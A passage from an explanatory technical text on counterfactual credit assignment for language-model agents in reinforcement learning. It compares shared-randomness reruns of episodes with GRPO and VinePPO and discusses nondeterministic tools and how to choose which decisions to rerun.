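*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applies common random numbers to agents that search a fixed collection of documents. The search tool always returns the same passages for the same query, so the only randomness is in how the model samples its words, which it does with the Gumbel-max rule.

The method replaces one turn of an episode with an alternative drawn using new random numbers, then reuses the original numbers for all later turns. The difference between the two final results is the turn's credit, which the method adds to the usual GRPO score.

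They tested this on seven sets of questions with a 3-billion-parameter model. The comparison included VinePPO, which uses fresh reruns to estimate the value of the situation before and after each turn. They also checked the credit for 1,036 decisions against advantages estimated from 128 reruns each. The last column gives the share of decisions whose credit had the wrong sign, leaving out those with an advantage close to zero.

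| Method | Correct answers | Text generated, relative to GRPO | Credit with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 1.0 | 31.8% |
| VinePPO | 40.8% | 3.2 | 18.6% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | 40.3% | 1.7 | 21.7% |
| Surio and colleagues | 42.7% | 1.7 | 6.9% |

Most of the improvement in credit comes from the shared luck. When Surio and colleagues used fresh luck but kept the rest of their method, the share of credits with the wrong sign rose to 20.4% and correct answers fell to 41.2%.

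"The same luck" is harder to define in a text than at a door. Suppose the alternative query is one word longer than the original. If the model draws its random numbers from a single list, every later word now gets the number originally used for the word after it, and the rest of the episode is in effect sampled with new luck. Lewis's test implies this result for such a program, but whether the agent would still have succeeded then depends on how many words the alternative query happens to contain.

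Surio and colleagues get around this by labelling each random number with its turn, line and position. If the texts get out of step, they realign at the next line. This raised the correlation between paired results from 0.29 with a single list to 0.57.

Both arrangements give the model the same probabilities and the same average credit, but they can give different answers about whether a particular episode would have succeeded after a different query. Rerunning the episode therefore also requires choosing a coupling, and the answer that Surio and colleagues describe as exact is exact only for their way of assigning the numbers.

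Even with good labels, the texts soon diverge. Surio and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often they stay identical. If the change shifts the model's probabilities by at most 1% at each position, the bound is 82% over ten tokens but only 14% over a hundred. Once the agent is reading different documents, the luck that led it to a good follow-up question may have no counterpart. The correlation between paired results was 0.72 for decisions that hardly mattered and 0.21 for those that mattered most. This isn't a serious problem for training, since large effects are easy to detect anyway, but it makes an episode harder to explain because "the same luck" has the least meaning for the decisions we most want to explain.

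### Tools and people that answer differently

Comparing reruns of an episode assumes that the environment will respond to the same action in the same way each time. Zhang notes that it may not, because web pages change, online services fail or refuse requests, and users are unpredictable. Saving the agent's text doesn't preserve the state of these pages, services or users. Even without tools, feeding a model its earlier text can give slightly different results from resuming its exact internal state. Zhang recommends running supposedly identical branches several times to see how much they differ, since a comparison can't reliably detect effects smaller than that variation.

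Li, Wang and colleagues trained only on tasks that passed a check for consistency over three reruns, so we can infer little from their results about less consistent environments. Surio and colleagues deliberately made their search tool unreliable by replacing each passage with probability 0.3. The correlation between paired results fell to 0.36, although their method still beat the fresh-luck version by 1.7 points. Unreliable tools make the average harder to estimate, but they weaken claims about a single episode more. For example, if a rerun fails because a website was down, we learn nothing about the original decision.

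Saving the tools' answers helps when the agent repeats a query, but an alternative query may be one that nobody has made before. Replaying a conversation with a person is even harder, because we can't make a customer forget the first one, and a simulated customer may not reply as the real one would have.

### Which decisions are worth testing?

If an agent makes 100 decisions and we rerun the episode once from each, the reruns take about 50 times as many steps as the original. Zhang notes that restoring the environment before each rerun can also take from seconds to minutes. Li, Wang and colleagues used at most four reruns per episode and still needed 321 GPU-hours, compared with 188 for GRPO with the same number of original episodes.

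They also measured how the benefit changes when reruns take more GPU time. With 48 GPU-hours for each method, their method solved 36.2% of the software issues when reruns took the normal amount of time, 34.8% when they took twice as long and 33.2% when they took four times as long. GRPO solved 33.4%, so the advantage had disappeared when reruns took four times as long.

The choice of decisions therefore matters a great deal, as the failure of random restarts to beat GRPO also suggests. Surio and colleagues choose at random, but with a probability proportional to

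$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{chance that the two results differ}}{\text{cost of the rerun}}}.$$

A decision that is four times as likely to show a difference gets twice the chance of a rerun. The method gives extra weight to results from decisions it rarely reruns, so that the average credit stays correct. When every decision had the same chance of a rerun, the share of correct answers fell from 42.7% to 41.9%.

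Li, Wang and colleagues prefer to rerun decisions where the model was uncertain, especially those that changed files, and skip any about which it was nearly sure. This saves reruns but leaves confident decisions untested, whether they were mistakes or successes. The deterministic robot always takes the key, so the method would never try leaving it, even though the robot would have won nothing without the key. Surio and colleagues draw the alternative from the agent's own policy, so for this robot the alternative would always be taking the key again, and the credit would be zero. To find out whether the prize depended on the key, we have to force the robot to leave it, which its policy would never do.
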